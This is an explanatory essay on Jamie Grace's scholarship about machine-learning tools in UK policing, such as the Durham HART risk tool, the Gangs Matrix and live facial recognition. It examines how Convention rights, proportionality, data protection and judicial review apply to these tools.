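# Jamie Grace on machine learning and human rights in criminal justice

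## Jamie Grace, the police tools he studies and the rights they affect

Jamie Grace is a legal academic in the north of England who studies how police forces in the United Kingdom use software to score, rank and identify people. Some of this software uses machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past records, such as arrests and convictions, and applies them to new people or cases. A force may use the output to decide where to send patrols, which crimes to investigate or how to treat someone under arrest. Grace asks which human rights those decisions affect, and whether existing law gives the people subject to them a workable way to object.

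Sheffield Hallam University lists Jamie Grace as a Senior Lecturer in Law whose main research interests are police technology and the prevention of domestic abuse. He taught at the University of Derby from 2007 until January 2014 and has been at Sheffield Hallam since. He also sits on bodies that scrutinise the police. He is Vice-Chair of an independent data ethics committee set up by the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, the elected official who oversees the region's force. *Improving Fairness and Equality in the Use of Police Intelligence Records*, a case study that Sheffield Hallam submitted to a national assessment of research, dates his appointment to June 2019. On the South Yorkshire Mayor's ethics panel, he holds the brief for digital technology and AI, according to the South Yorkshire Mayoral Combined Authority. He is therefore something of an insider, and he helped create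 some of the safeguards he writes about, including ALGO-CARE, a checklist for police algorithms.

His writing on police algorithms runs from 2016 to 2023, so his descriptions of particular tools and the law around them are several years old. His university's list of his work has nothing later on the subject. The newest item on it is a 2024 article on Clare's Law, the scheme under which police may warn people about a partner's violent past.

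The first of these papers examined which forces used such software, a basic fact that was not publicly known. In February 2016 Grace and Marion Oswald, then at the University of Winchester, sent every UK police force the same freedom of information request. Oswald and Grace (2016), in *Intelligence, policing and the use of algorithmic analysis*, report 43 responses covering 45 forces, a response rate of 90%. In six responses (14%), police acknowledged some computational analysis of intelligence, the often fragmentary information they collect to track and predict crime. The uses ranged from profiling individuals to linking entries across police databases, and four of the six responses described software that assessed or ranked risk. Only three gave any indication of who had written the software.

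The 14% is probably a minimum. Some forces withheld information on policing or national security grounds, and forces interpreted the key terms differently. The request also asked about intelligence, which is narrower than police data in general. Oswald and Grace mention that Kent Police used PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts where crime will happen from crime records, yet Kent is not among the forces that said yes.

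### How Convention rights reach a police force

The rights in Grace's work come from the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), a treaty that the UK ratified in 1951. Until the Human Rights Act 1998 came into force in October 2000, a person who wanted to rely on the Convention against the police generally had to take a case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The Act lets people rely on most of the Convention's rights in domestic courts. Section 6 makes it unlawful for a public authority, including a police force, to act incompatibly with one of these rights unless an Act of Parliament leaves it no choice. A victim of a breach can bring a claim under section 7, and the court can grant a remedy under section 8, such as an order overturning the decision or, in some cases, damages.

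Courts must read statutes compatibly with Convention rights so far as possible. Where that fails, a higher court may declare the statute incompatible, but it stays in force until Parliament changes it. Statewatch's *England and Wales growing gap between power and regulation of police AI*, published in August 2026, notes that no specific legal basis governs police use of AI in England and Wales. A claimant challenging police software will therefore usually be attacking a force's own choices, which fall under section 6, rather than a statute.

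A police force can justify interfering with some rights but not others. Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, is absolute, so neither cost nor public safety can excuse a breach. The state may interfere with the rights in Article 8 (private and family life), Article 10 (expression) and Article 11 (assembly and association) if the interference has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim such as preventing crime, and is proportionate to that aim. Most arguments about police data concern these conditions.

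Articles 6 and 14 fit neither description neatly. Article 6 guarantees a fair hearing. A court will not let other interests outweigh the overall fairness of a trial, though it may accept restrictions on particular elements, such as access to sensitive evidence. Article 14 prohibits discrimination only in the enjoyment of the other Convention rights, so a claimant has to connect the unequal treatment to one of them.

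When Grace finished his most recent survey of the field in September 2021, the Act's future was in doubt because a government review was under way and a prominent critic of the Act had just become Justice Secretary. The Act has survived, and in a later answer to Parliament on biometrics, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, the government names it among the laws that forces must follow when they use facial recognition.

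### The 2019 essay and the map of tools and rights

In November 2019, Grace posted an essay on several of these rights, *Machine Learning Technologies and Their Inherent Human Rights Issues in Criminal Justice*, which became a chapter in a 2022 book. He describes it as an introductory exploration. It covers privacy, racial discrimination, the "chilling" of free expression (people holding back because the state may be watching) and the right of crime victims to dignified treatment.

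The essay has three case studies. One is about the "mining" of rape complainants' mobile phones for evidence that prosecutors may have to disclose to the defence. Grace treats the use of machine learning here as hypothetical, and says it might ease or worsen the conflict between the complainant's rights and the defendant's. A program could find the few relevant messages and spare the complainant from having an officer read the rest, but easier searching could also encourage police to ask for the whole phone every time. The next case study is about live facial recognition, in which software compares the faces of people in a public place with images of suspects.

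The last case study, on governance, describes how UK police have developed useful forms of self-regulation for their algorithms. Grace concludes that the "politics of information" needs to catch up with the "politics of public protection", phrases he takes from the scholars Lyon and Nash. In other words, public debate about what the state does with personal data has lagged behind the demand for protection from dangerous people. This problem is more political than legal, which helps to explain why Grace gives so much attention to committees and codes of practice as well as to courts.

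Four years later, Grace (2023) gave a more systematic account in *Exploring algorithmic justice for policing data analytics in the United Kingdom*, sorting the tools by use and matching each use to the Convention rights it is most likely to engage.

| Use of the tool | What a force does with the output | Main Convention rights |
|---|---|---|
| Hotspot mapping | Directs patrols and searches to places where the software forecasts crime | Article 8 |
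| Case triage | Decides which reported crimes deserve a full investigation | Article 3 |
| Offender scoring | Selects people for police attention or intervention | Articles 6 and 8 |
| Facial recognition | Looks for people in live or recorded images | Articles 8, 10 and 11 |

Grace argues that each use warrants its own statutory code of practice because the rights affected differ from one use to the next. He and Oswald had already warned in 2016 against a single rule for all police algorithms.

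Which rights a tool affects depends heavily on what officers do with its output. A hotspot map need not name anyone, but Grace is concerned that a senior officer may rely on it when authorising searches under section 60 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, which lets police stop people in a given area without suspecting them of anything. The interference with Article 8 rights then comes from the search. If the map led only to an extra foot patrol, the Article 8 argument would be much weaker, and a claimant would have to show how the forecast contributed to a stop.

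The connection is more direct with offender scoring because the software assigns a number or category to a person. Avon and Somerset Constabulary and Bristol City Council, for example, developed a joint database that can show risk scores for children in 54,000 families. Grace points out that such scores guide interventions in people's private lives, and that those people may not know a score was used. This secrecy is one reason he adds Article 6, although a police intervention is not a trial and it is debatable how far the Article applies at this early stage. Facial recognition also involves Articles 10 and 11, because cameras at a protest may deter people from attending even if officers stop nobody.

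Article 14 has no separate row in the table. Grace treats bias as a concern across the whole field, and *'Algorithmic impropriety' in UK policing?* (Grace, 2019) lists it among the fears about every use of algorithms in policing.

### Victims as well as suspects

Grace's work concerns the rights of victims as well as suspects, as the triage row shows. Kent's force has used the Evidence-Based Investigative Tool, or EBIT, a statistical model that helps to decide which reports of high-volume crime officers should pursue. It is meant to make efficient use of investigators' time, but if it gives a case a low score, the person who reported the crime loses out. Grace says that EBIT threatens victims' access to justice in this way, and that it has attracted far less public scrutiny than tools that score offenders.

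The legal argument starts from Article 3, which forbids officials to ill-treat people and also requires the state to investigate serious ill-treatment by private individuals. In *Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis v DSD* (2018), two women whom the taxi driver John Worboys had attacked sued the Metropolitan Police for failing to investigate him properly. The Supreme Court found for them, and a majority held that serious mistakes in a single investigation can breach Article 3 even if the force's general systems are sound. Grace applies this to triage. If a force shelves a serious case on an algorithm's recommendation, and the decision later proves to have been an "egregious error", the force may have failed in its duty to investigate.

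This argument probably has limited application to EBIT itself, because the tool handles high-volume crime, much of which will fall below the level of severity that Article 3 requires. A decision is also not egregious merely because it turns out badly, and a force could reasonably defend dropping a case that had no witnesses or forensic evidence. The argument is strongest where the model treated a report as routine even though it contained signs of serious violence or sexual abuse that a competent officer would have noticed. Because Article 3 is absolute, the force could not defend such a decision by showing that triage had saved money overall.

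Duties to victims can also be a reason to use predictive tools. The research digest The Living Library summarises another of Grace's 2023 chapters in *Female Victims of Gendered Violence, Their Human Rights*. The chapter begins from the state's obligation to protect victims of partner violence. It examines whether police should invest in predicting such violence, and links that investment to better oversight of machine learning. Grace therefore treats human rights law as more than a limit on these tools, and a police force that ignores a reliable warning may also have a human rights problem.

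### HART, the Durham risk tool

The tool Grace knows best is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which belongs to the offender-scoring row. Durham Constabulary, a force in the north-east of England, used it to sort arrested people by their risk of reoffending. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment Policing Models*, describe it as one of the first algorithmic models that a UK force used operationally. One of the paper's four authors, Sheena Urwin, worked for Durham Constabulary, so the paper draws on inside knowledge but is not an entirely independent audit.

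HART is a random forest, a machine learning method that combines the results of many decision trees. Each tree uses a series of questions about the arrested person to place them in a category, and the forecast is the category that the most trees produce. The developers built the model from about 104,000 past custody records. It used 34 pieces of information about each person, 29 of them about previous offending. The others were age, gender, two measures based on home postcode, and the number of police intelligence reports about the person. One postcode measure came from Mosaic, a product of the data company Experian that classifies neighbourhoods. The campaign group Big Brother Watch objected that such data can stand in for ethnicity. Durham later removed the Mosaic data, though Grace notes that accounts of the reason differ.

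The forecast covered the two years after the arrest and had three possible outcomes:

- High risk: the person would commit a serious offence, such as homicide, robbery or a sexual crime.
- Moderate risk: the person would offend, but not seriously.
- Low risk: the person would not offend.

HART's middle category was meant to help custody officers identify people for Checkpoint, a Durham scheme aimed at those at moderate risk. Checkpoint let some offenders avoid prosecution if they kept to a contract, typically lasting four months, that dealt with causes of their offending such as addiction or poor mental health. The officer still made the decision, but a person whom the model wrongly placed in the high-risk group could lose a chance to stay out of court, which could affect their rights to privacy and a fair hearing.

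HART scored more than 12,000 people between 2016 and 2021, according to figures the campaign group Fair Trials obtained through a freedom of information request. Durham no longer uses it, but it remains a useful example because its design is unusually well documented for a police tool.

### What police use now

Much more is now known about AI tools in criminal justice than in 2016. Northumbria University's *AI in policing* (2026) presents the results of PROBabLE Futures, a research project that identified 70 AI tools in use, on trial or in development across criminal justice in England and Wales. Of these, 27 were live and about 34 were in trials or pilots, and commercial vendors supplied just over half. Oswald, Grace's co-author from 2016, works on the project and contributed to its interim report, *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Lawal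 and colleagues, 2025). The difference between the two counts is not a direct measure of growth, because the earlier study counted replies from forces about intelligence analysis and the later one counted tools of every kind.

The mix of tools has also changed. The list now includes facial recognition and crime prediction alongside programs that triage calls to contact centres, transcribe recordings, redact documents, draft witness statements and search digital evidence. Statewatch reports that 41 of the 70 tools can analyse material, 19 can combine inputs to enrich or predict, and 28 can generate new content, with some tools counted more than once. Public funding covers a similar mix. In a March 2026 answer, Lord Hanson of Flint, a Home Office minister, said the government had allocated £50 million to areas such as facial recognition, deepfake detection and control-room automation (Parallel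 Parliament, *Police*, 2026).

Grace's four-part classification still covers the tools that single out a place, a case or a person. It has no obvious category for a program that drafts witness statements, yet an error in such a statement could end up in a prosecution file and raise an Article 6 problem more directly than a hotspot map would.

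## Privacy: collecting data, scoring people and keeping the records

Every tool that Grace studies depends on information about people, so Article 8 comes up throughout his work. A court first decides whether the state has interfered with the claimant's private life, then whether the interference had a legal basis and was proportionate. If the court finds no interference, the police don't have to justify what they did.

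### Public posts and private life

UK courts often begin by asking whether the claimant had a "reasonable expectation of privacy" in the information. In 2015 the government named Salman Butt, the editor of an Islamic website, in a press release about extremist speakers at universities, after a Home Office unit had compiled information about him. The High Court held in 2017 that he could not reasonably expect privacy for views he had made public himself, at least where officials monitored them only lightly or occasionally. The Court of Appeal later agreed on this point. Grace (2021), in *'Algorithmic Impropriety' in UK Policing Contexts*, describes the case as one about police monitoring. The unit was part of the Home Office, not the police, but the reasoning applies just as well to an officer reading public social media posts.

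Grace argued in 2019 that this test causes problems when tools mix public and confidential data. The Gangs Matrix drew heavily on material its users found online, alongside police intelligence. If a program combines a teenager's public videos with his arrest record and an informant's report, the videos alone may fall outside Article 8, yet the combined score may reveal something about him that no single item does. A court that considers each item separately could miss this. Grace also cites the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt, who argues that the law should protect the groups into which software sorts people, because members may not know that the group exists.

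The difficulty is probably smaller than the 2019 article suggests. In *Rotaru v Romania* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights held that even public information can fall within private life once the authorities systematically collect and store it. The UK Supreme Court took the same approach in 2015 to police records of a man's attendance at public demonstrations. A database that gathers posts about named people and scores them is systematic. Grace wrote in 2021 that most of the data in such a tool will be confidential, and that people will typically have a reasonable expectation of privacy in it.

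The harder cases involve officers who occasionally look someone up and record little. In a 2018 review of the Gangs Matrix, the Mayor of London's policing office thought intensive, repeated viewing of one person's public posts might amount to surveillance that needs formal authorisation. It admitted that the threshold was hard to define.

### *Bridges* and the legal basis for facial recognition

An interference with private life must be "in accordance with the law", but this does not always require an Act of Parliament. The High Court said in *Butt* that officials may act without a specific statutory power if clear and accessible rules govern their actions. Those rules need safeguards on how long officials keep the data, who else may see it and how they destroy it. UK police have long gathered intelligence under the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. Grace suggests that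 this reliance on common law may be the fundamental problem, because Parliament has never specifically authorised machine learning tools for analysing that intelligence.

The leading case is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, which *Regulating use by law enforcement authorities of live facial recognition technology* identifies as the first in the UK on the legality of live facial recognition. South Wales Police had cameras running near Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, when he was in a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. The software measured the faces of passers-by, compared them with a watchlist and deleted the measurements almost at once if it found no match. Bridges was not on the watchlist and no officer approached him.

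The High Court accepted in 2019 that even this brief scan interfered with Article 8, but found it lawful. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal disagreed about the legal basis, because the force's policies gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. It also found a breach of equality law.

Grace says the Article 8 part of the *Bridges* ruling "feels permissive". He compares it with two cases the UK lost in Strasbourg: *S and Marper* (2008), about the DNA and fingerprints of people who had not been convicted, and *Catt* (2019), about intelligence on a protester. Neither defeat stopped the police from keeping that kind of data. The ruling in *Bridges* follows the same pattern, since the judges objected to gaps in the rules and not to the cameras. Grace cites the legal scholars Joe Purshouse and Liz Campbell, who note that a force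 might fix the defect with an internal policy that limits its officers' discretion. Grace does not blame the judges, because he thinks imposing a moratorium on a technology is a job for parliaments.

The rest of the judgment supports his reading. The Court of Appeal said that the deployments would have been proportionate if their legal basis had been sound, because the effect on Bridges was negligible. It also said that a negligible effect did not gain weight because the cameras had scanned many other people too. Bridges's lawyer had described a future in which cameras across the country track people's movements, but the court declined to rule on a situation that "may arise in the future". Much of the concern about live facial recognition is about its use on a mass scale, but a court that considers its effect on one man on two occasions is likely to find the harm small.

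Forces could therefore continue with better policies, and in 2022 the College of Policing, the professional body for the police, issued national guidance on live facial recognition. Parliament has been slower. The Home Office opened a consultation on a new legal framework only in December 2025. Forces still rely on the common law, legislation on human rights, data protection and equality, a code of practice on surveillance cameras, and the College's guidance.

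The PROBabLE Futures researchers, who counted 70 AI tools in criminal justice, replied to the consultation in February 2026. Their response, *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use* (2026), calls the reform a "once-in-a-generation opportunity". They warn that voluntary standards, combined with narrow and overly permissive legislation, would allow disproportionate surveillance to spread. They call for regulation that puts principles such as proportionality and validity into practice.

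### Four questions about one score

The proportionality test that Grace uses comes from *R (Quila) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011), an immigration case. The Home Office had raised the minimum age for a marriage visa from 18 to 21 to deter forced marriages, which also kept apart young couples who had married freely. The Supreme Court found a breach of Article 8. Lord Wilson's judgment breaks proportionality into four questions:

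1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Is there a rational connection between the measure and the aim?
3. Does the measure go no further than it needs to?
4. Does it strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests?

A police force might use a risk score that marks one young man as a likely source of gang violence. The force can easily show that preventing violence is an important aim. To show a rational connection between the score and that aim, it needs some evidence that people with high scores commit more violence than people with low ones. A general belief that data helps the police would not be enough.

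The data used to calculate the score partly determines whether it intrudes on privacy more than necessary. Grace discusses the National Data Analytics Solution, a Home Office-funded project based at West Midlands Police, whose early data covered about five million identifiable people. According to a *New Scientist* report that he quotes, the software found nearly 1,400 indicators that could help predict crime, about 30 of which were particularly powerful. Grace suggests that designers should identify and screen out information with little predictive power. Under that approach, a force would struggle to justify using hundreds of weak indicators if a few dozen predicted crime almost as well. It would also have to explain why it chose daily police attention over something milder, such as an offer of support.

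A court can reject a tool that works if it does not strike a fair balance. Grace proposes asking the fair balance question about each item of data. The Gangs Matrix, for example, used information about victims to assess the risk of offending. Being the victim of an attack may well help predict later violence, but it is a harsh reason for the police to treat a teenager as a greater threat.

### The Gangs Matrix

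The Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix was a scoring system that didn't use machine learning. Officers graded each person, and the grade determined how much attention that person received. Grace uses the matrix as his main example because the people on it faced the same problems that a more advanced tool would cause.

| Grade | Share of people, September 2018 | What the grade led to |
|---|---|---|
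| Red | 4% | Daily activity under a plan involving several agencies, and an assessment for a Criminal Behaviour Order, a court order that restricts someone's conduct |
| Amber | 31% | A similar plan with less frequent activity, and no automatic assessment for an order |
| Green | 65% | Diversion or engagement, mainly by one agency |

If the scores were accurate, the case for the red grade is easy to understand, since the police were concentrating on a few people they believed posed a serious risk. The green grade is much harder to defend, because some people in it had a harm score of zero and some had never scored above zero. Keeping them on a gang database did little to prevent violence, and it exposed them to police attention and to a label that other agencies could see.

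In the year to May 2018, 82.3% of the people on the Matrix were Black, Asian or minority ethnic. Londoners from these groups therefore bore most of the intrusion, though the percentage alone does not prove discrimination. Grace writes that the Matrix had become, to an extent, a way of "managing and calibrating the criminal punishment" of thousands of Black teenage boys.

The Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, issued an enforcement notice against the force in November 2018 for breaches of data protection law. A month later the mayor's office published its review, which recommended a thorough reappraisal of everyone in the green category by the end of 2019. The review also criticised the force for having no clear public document explaining how the Matrix worked. This was a practical problem, and it also weakened the legal basis, because people cannot foresee how rules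 will affect them if they cannot read them.

Sharing the data made the intrusion worse. The Commissioner fined the London borough of Newham £145,000 for sending unredacted Matrix records to partner organisations. Details of more than 200 people reached gang members through Snapchat in 2017, and some of the people listed later became victims of gang violence. This does not prove that the leak caused the attacks, but it shows why even a low grade on the Matrix could be harmful.

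Grace argues that the force should have deleted the zero-score profiles immediately. He relies on section 47(3) of the Data Protection Act 2018, which restricts the use of data when nobody can establish whether it is accurate. The provision is weaker than he suggests, because it requires the police to restrict the data rather than delete it. It also applies where the person concerned has disputed the data's accuracy, which people cannot do if they do not know they are on a database. The ordinary duty to keep personal data no longer than necessary better supports his conclusion.

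The Matrix ended after Grace had written about it. Awate Suleman, a musician, and the campaign group UNJUST brought a judicial review with help from the civil liberties organisation Liberty. In the settlement of November 2022, the Metropolitan Police accepted that its operation of the Matrix was unlawful and breached Article 8. It agreed to remove more than 1,000 people it had assessed as low risk. In February 2024 the force abandoned the Matrix and replaced it with the Violence Harm Assessment. Article 8 helped to end the practice, but about four years passed between the enforcement notice and the settlement, and no court worked through the four questions.

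### How long police may keep a record

*Catt v United Kingdom* (2019) concerned John Catt, an elderly peace campaigner. The police did not regard him as violent, but their "domestic extremism" database held records of demonstrations he had attended. The UK Supreme Court ruled for the police in 2015, but the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 8. No rule set a definite maximum period for keeping the data, so Catt had to rely on officers diligently applying what the court called "highly flexible safeguards". The court said effective safeguards must make deletion possible once keeping the data becomes disproportionate.

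Grace takes two lessons from *Catt*. The first is that police may record intelligence under the common law and analyse it to predict risk. The second is that the longer they keep information about an innocent or fairly harmless person, the harder it is to justify keeping it. The second lesson is sound, but the first is more generous to the police than the judgment requires, because the Strasbourg court expressed concern about the legal basis and did not finally decide the point.

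Predictive tools create a strong incentive to keep old records. West Midlands Police proposed a tool that would select more than 8,000 "high harm offenders" from nearly half a million people, using data that sometimes went back 20 years. The force later told its ethics committee that the tool would profile only people with charges or convictions, though it might also use police intelligence about them. Under *Catt*, the force would need a reason to keep using a minor entry from 20 years earlier, particularly if the person had stayed out of trouble since.

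The Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974 offers limited help. It generally treats people with "spent" convictions as if they had not committed the offence, but Grace points to a 2001 High Court decision, *N v Governor of HMP Dartmoor*, which suggests that this protection does not always apply when officials are acting to protect the public. *Catt* also leaves open what should happen to a model trained on a record that the police later delete. The model does not change unless someone retrains it.

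### Trying out unproven tools

A police force may be unable to show that a new tool works until officers have used it. Oswald and colleagues therefore propose "experimental" proportionality, under which a court would allow a public body to use an algorithm for a limited time and under controls while the evidence of its benefits was still incomplete.

Oswald and colleagues argue that custody officers already predict who will reoffend, and that no one should assume they do it well. If courts demanded proof of success before any live use, the police might never discover whether software could improve those decisions. HART, the Durham risk tool, had some features of a real experiment. Oswald and colleagues describe a validation study on records that had not been used to build the model, and officers using the first version had to make their own forecasts so that the force could compare them with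 the model's. They would exclude some decisions from experimental treatment, such as those that affect the right to life or the fundamentals of a fair trial, and suggest that algorithms should have no part in them at all.

The objection is that people under arrest bear the risk before anyone knows whether there is a benefit. They did not volunteer to be test subjects, and a wrong forecast could exclude them from a scheme that keeps people out of court. In *From wild west to responsible AI testing in the wild*, Yeung (2025) examines live facial recognition trials in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice between 2016 and 2020, and similarly argues that real-world tests can produce useful evidence but can also cause harm and wrongfully interfere with people's rights. The deployments that scanned Ed Bridges took place in this period.

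HART's history strengthens the objection. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police* reports that the tool was used on more than 12,000 people over about five years, which is a lot for a controlled trial. The reported benefit over human judgement was small, according to Police Professional's *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, and the full academic study had yet to appear. A marginal improvement would justify only a modest intrusion, though it would not necessarily make the experiment disproportionate.

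Experimental proportionality is easiest to defend when a police force has first done all the testing it can without affecting anyone. Durham police could measure HART's accuracy on old custody records whose outcomes they already knew. They needed a live trial only to learn how officers would respond to the forecasts and whether their decisions would improve. A court could reasonably expect such a trial to have a fixed end date, a published measure of success and a commitment to stop if the tool fell short.

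These conditions matter more now that forces are testing so many products. *Beyond Responsible AI*, from the Society of Evidence Based Policing, lists trials of policy assistants, automated redaction, intelligence analysis, risk assessment and live facial recognition. It argues that forces should learn whether the tools help in practice as well as whether they work technically.

### How strong a check is proportionality?

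In his 2019 article, Grace writes that proportionality is "designed to be flexible" and suggests that a bad algorithm may be less likely to pass older common law standards of fair procedure. His concern is reasonable, because a force can nearly always point to an important aim, and judges tend to give the police some room in deciding how to pursue it. The outcome also depends so much on the facts of each case that a ruling on one tool may give little guidance about the next.

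Even so, governments do lose on proportionality, as the Home Office did in *Quila* and the UK did in *S and Marper* and *Catt*. In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), the authorities used facial recognition to identify and find a man who had travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a protester. The Strasbourg court held that this breached Article 8 because he had done nothing violent or dangerous. UK courts must take Strasbourg judgments into account.

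The claimants in these cases could each point to a serious effect on their own lives, but Bridges could not. Proportionality seems to be a fairly strong check when the state singles out a harmless person, and a weak one when it intrudes slightly on very large numbers of people. This is partly because the test is flexible, but also because it focuses on a single claimant and so doesn't weigh the total effect of a technology. On this view, a person with a zero score on a gang database has a much better Article 8 case than someone who walks past a camera.

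Parliament can make the test stricter by turning it into specific duties, as it has done for the phones of rape complainants. Complainants were under considerable pressure to hand over their phones. Grace reports that when West Midlands Police analysed its own rape investigations, it found that failure to obtain the complainant's phone data was the second most influential factor in whether charges followed, after the time the lead investigator spent on the case.

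The Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 now governs these searches. Under the Act, police may extract information only if the phone's user voluntarily hands over the phone and agrees to the extraction. An officer must reasonably believe that the phone contains information relevant to a reasonable line of enquiry, and must be satisfied that extracting it is necessary and proportionate. If the extraction risks obtaining other material, the officer must consider whether there is another practicable way to get the information. The police must also explain in writing what they want and why, and tell the user that they may refuse and that refusing alone will not end the investigation.

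A complainant can use these duties to challenge a search without persuading a judge that the overall balance of interests is in their favour. But the Act covers the extraction of data and has no specific rules for software that searches the messages afterwards.

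## Opaque scores, fair hearings and the right to an explanation

To argue that a police score is disproportionate, a person needs to know roughly what produced it. Grace's 2019 article uses the term "decisional opacity" for cases where almost nobody can explain how a score was produced. He calls a machine learning tool a "black box" because the statistics behind its forecasts are too complex for almost anyone to fully understand. He treats this as a problem of natural justice, the common law principle that people should know the case against them and be able to answer it.

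### Complexity and secrecy

A single decision tree of the kind HART combined is easy to read. Someone could trace one person's path through every tree in the model, but the result would not be a reason in the ordinary sense. The same fact, such as age, may count against a person in one tree and in their favour in another, depending on the answers that came before it. Oswald and colleagues write that HART has more than 4.2 million decision points. Durham could publish them all, they say, but readers would need a huge amount of time and effort to understand them.

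Secrecy is a different problem, because a supplier or police force may know how a tool works and refuse to say, either to protect a commercial product or to stop people gaming it. For example, Yeung and Harkens (2023) note in *How do 'technical' design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools* that the Metropolitan Police listed some of the factors in the Gangs Matrix harm score but never published their weights, and referred only to a "complex scoring system".

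A court can deal with secrecy by ordering disclosure, but that does little about complexity, because the claimant would receive 4.2 million decision points. A short account of which facts about him mattered most, and which changes would have put him in another category, would help him more.

### *Loomis* and the advisory score

The best-known case on a secret score comes from Wisconsin. Eric Loomis's sentencing judge had seen a report containing risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose owner would not reveal how the tool weighted its data. Loomis argued that this denied him due process, the US constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the score had not determined it and the judge had kept enough discretion. The court added that Loomis could check the personal information used in the score. It also required future reports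 to warn judges about the tool's limits, including its secrecy.

The reasoning is not fully convincing. A judge receives a score because it may influence the sentence, and a defendant who confirms that his criminal record is correct still cannot tell whether the tool gives it a sensible weight. But Grace expects UK courts to readily make the same distinction between advising and deciding.

### Why Article 6 offers limited help

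Grace has low expectations of Article 6. He writes that a police force accused of breaching it would "inevitably" reply that its algorithm only advises and that an officer makes the decision.

The force may not need that reply, because Article 6 applies only when someone is determining a criminal charge or a person's civil rights and obligations. An arrested person probably faces a "charge" in the Convention's broad sense, but a risk score does not decide whether he is guilty. In *R (R) v Durham Constabulary* (2005), officers from the force that later used HART had given a teenage boy a final warning for indecent assault without asking for his consent. The House of Lords held that the warning did not determine a criminal charge, because it ended any prospect of prosecution. Refusing someone diversion leaves prosecution open, but a trial would then determine the charge, with the usual Article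 6 protections. A claimant would also struggle to show a civil right to a place on a discretionary scheme such as Checkpoint.

Article 6 becomes much more useful once a score is used in court. Yeung and Harkens mention allegations that the Gangs Matrix served as evidence in prosecutions for gang-related offences. A defendant in such a case could demand disclosure and challenge the score directly. The same should apply if the police relied on a score when asking a court to restrict someone's conduct. Grace's conclusion about Article 6 therefore seems right for most police scores, though mainly because officers use them before any hearing.

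The "advisory" label may also become inaccurate. People tend to accept a computer's recommendations (automation bias), and an officer who has seen hundreds of forecasts may stop questioning them. Grace argues that strong evidence of this would support a legal challenge under the common law rather than Article 6.

The evidence is mixed on whether HART left custody officers free to use their own judgement. Oswald and colleagues report that officers' own forecasts matched the model's only 55.5% of the time. Officers clearly formed their own views, but the figure compares forecasts, not final decisions, so it cannot show how often they deferred to the model. Oswald and colleagues also say that the model would not restrict officers' options. Yet according to Yeung and Harkens, only people with a moderate forecast were eligible for Checkpoint. If custody staff treated that as a firm rule, the score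 excluded everyone in the high-risk group before an officer had exercised any discretion.

### Algorithmic impropriety and a refused diversion

Grace's alternative is judicial review. Early in his 2019 article, he says he is not calling for a new ground of review called algorithmic impropriety, though he later refers to it as a "supplementary ground". The first description fits better, because algorithmic impropriety combines arguments that already exist. The common law also requires fair procedure in administrative decisions, including those of police officers. Grace cites *R (Wooder) v Feggetter* (2002), in which Lord Justice Sedley observed that the common law can offer more protection than Article 6. Section 11 of the Human Rights Act preserves that extra protection.

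Suppose the police arrest a man for theft. The model forecasts high risk, the custody officer refuses him diversion and he is charged. He has spent six months in drug treatment, and two of the intelligence reports that raised his score are about his brother.

He might first rely on natural justice. From *Ridge v Baldwin* (1964), Grace takes three requirements: an unbiased decision-maker, notice of the allegations and a chance to answer them. Notice matters most here, because a man who does not know about the score cannot point out that it is based on a mix-up with his brother. The police could reply that custody decisions must be quick and that he can defend himself at trial. A sensible compromise would be to tell him his category and the main facts behind it, and let him respond before the officer decides.

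Grace suggests that designers who deliberately accept more of one kind of error may create an appearance of bias in the legal sense. This argument is harder to make because it extends a test that judges normally apply to people with a personal stake or a closed mind.

The man could also ask for reasons. English law has no general duty to give them, although fairness sometimes requires it. He would learn very little from being told that the model rated him high risk. Opacity does the most damage when the score is the only reason for the refusal. If the officer had refused because of a recent assault, she could say so without explaining how the model works.

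His best argument is probably that the officer ignored something relevant. Grace draws a parallel with the 2018 case in which the High Court overturned the Parole Board's decision to release John Worboys because the board had not considered evidence of his wider offending. Oswald and colleagues accept that HART lacked data from other local agencies, other forces and national police systems, and say officers must therefore apply their own judgement. An officer who refused diversion on the score alone, without asking about the drug treatment, would have missed the kind of fact the model could not take into account.

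Yeung and Harkens go further and argue that the forecast itself may be legally irrelevant. HART's developers used arrest data, but the police arrest some people who have done nothing wrong and never catch others who have. Their example is pre-trial detention, where a prediction of re-arrest could not by itself meet the requirements of the Bail Act 1976. The argument is weaker for diversion, because the force has more freedom to choose its criteria and the chance of another arrest has some bearing on them. But they are right that such a tool is an "arrest predictor", and an officer who thinks it predicts crime has misunderstood the evidence.

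The last argument concerns fettering, which happens when a public body follows a policy so rigidly that it makes no real decision. Under *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), a public body may have a policy but must listen to "someone with something new to say". A rule that excluded every high-risk person from diversion, whatever they said, would fail that test.

If the man won, the court would normally send the decision back to the police, who could refuse him again for better reasons. The court could also deny him a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been the same. Judges are also reluctant to interrupt prosecutions. Algorithmic impropriety is therefore likely to be more useful for challenging a force's general policy than for helping one defendant.

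### Can the police show that a prediction is accurate?

Data protection law might let the man challenge the score itself. In 2019 Grace thought the strongest argument came from section 47(3) of the Data Protection Act 2018, the restriction on unverifiable data that he later applied to the Gangs Matrix. Restriction could mean moving the score to a separate system or blocking officers' access to it.

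Grace asks whether anyone can show that a prediction is accurate, since strictly the police would have to wait and see what the person does. He recognises that in practice a court might accept a forecast that the police had made as carefully as possible and kept up to date. But he doubts whether a forecast would meet that standard if its designers knowingly accepted less accuracy for people in that category.

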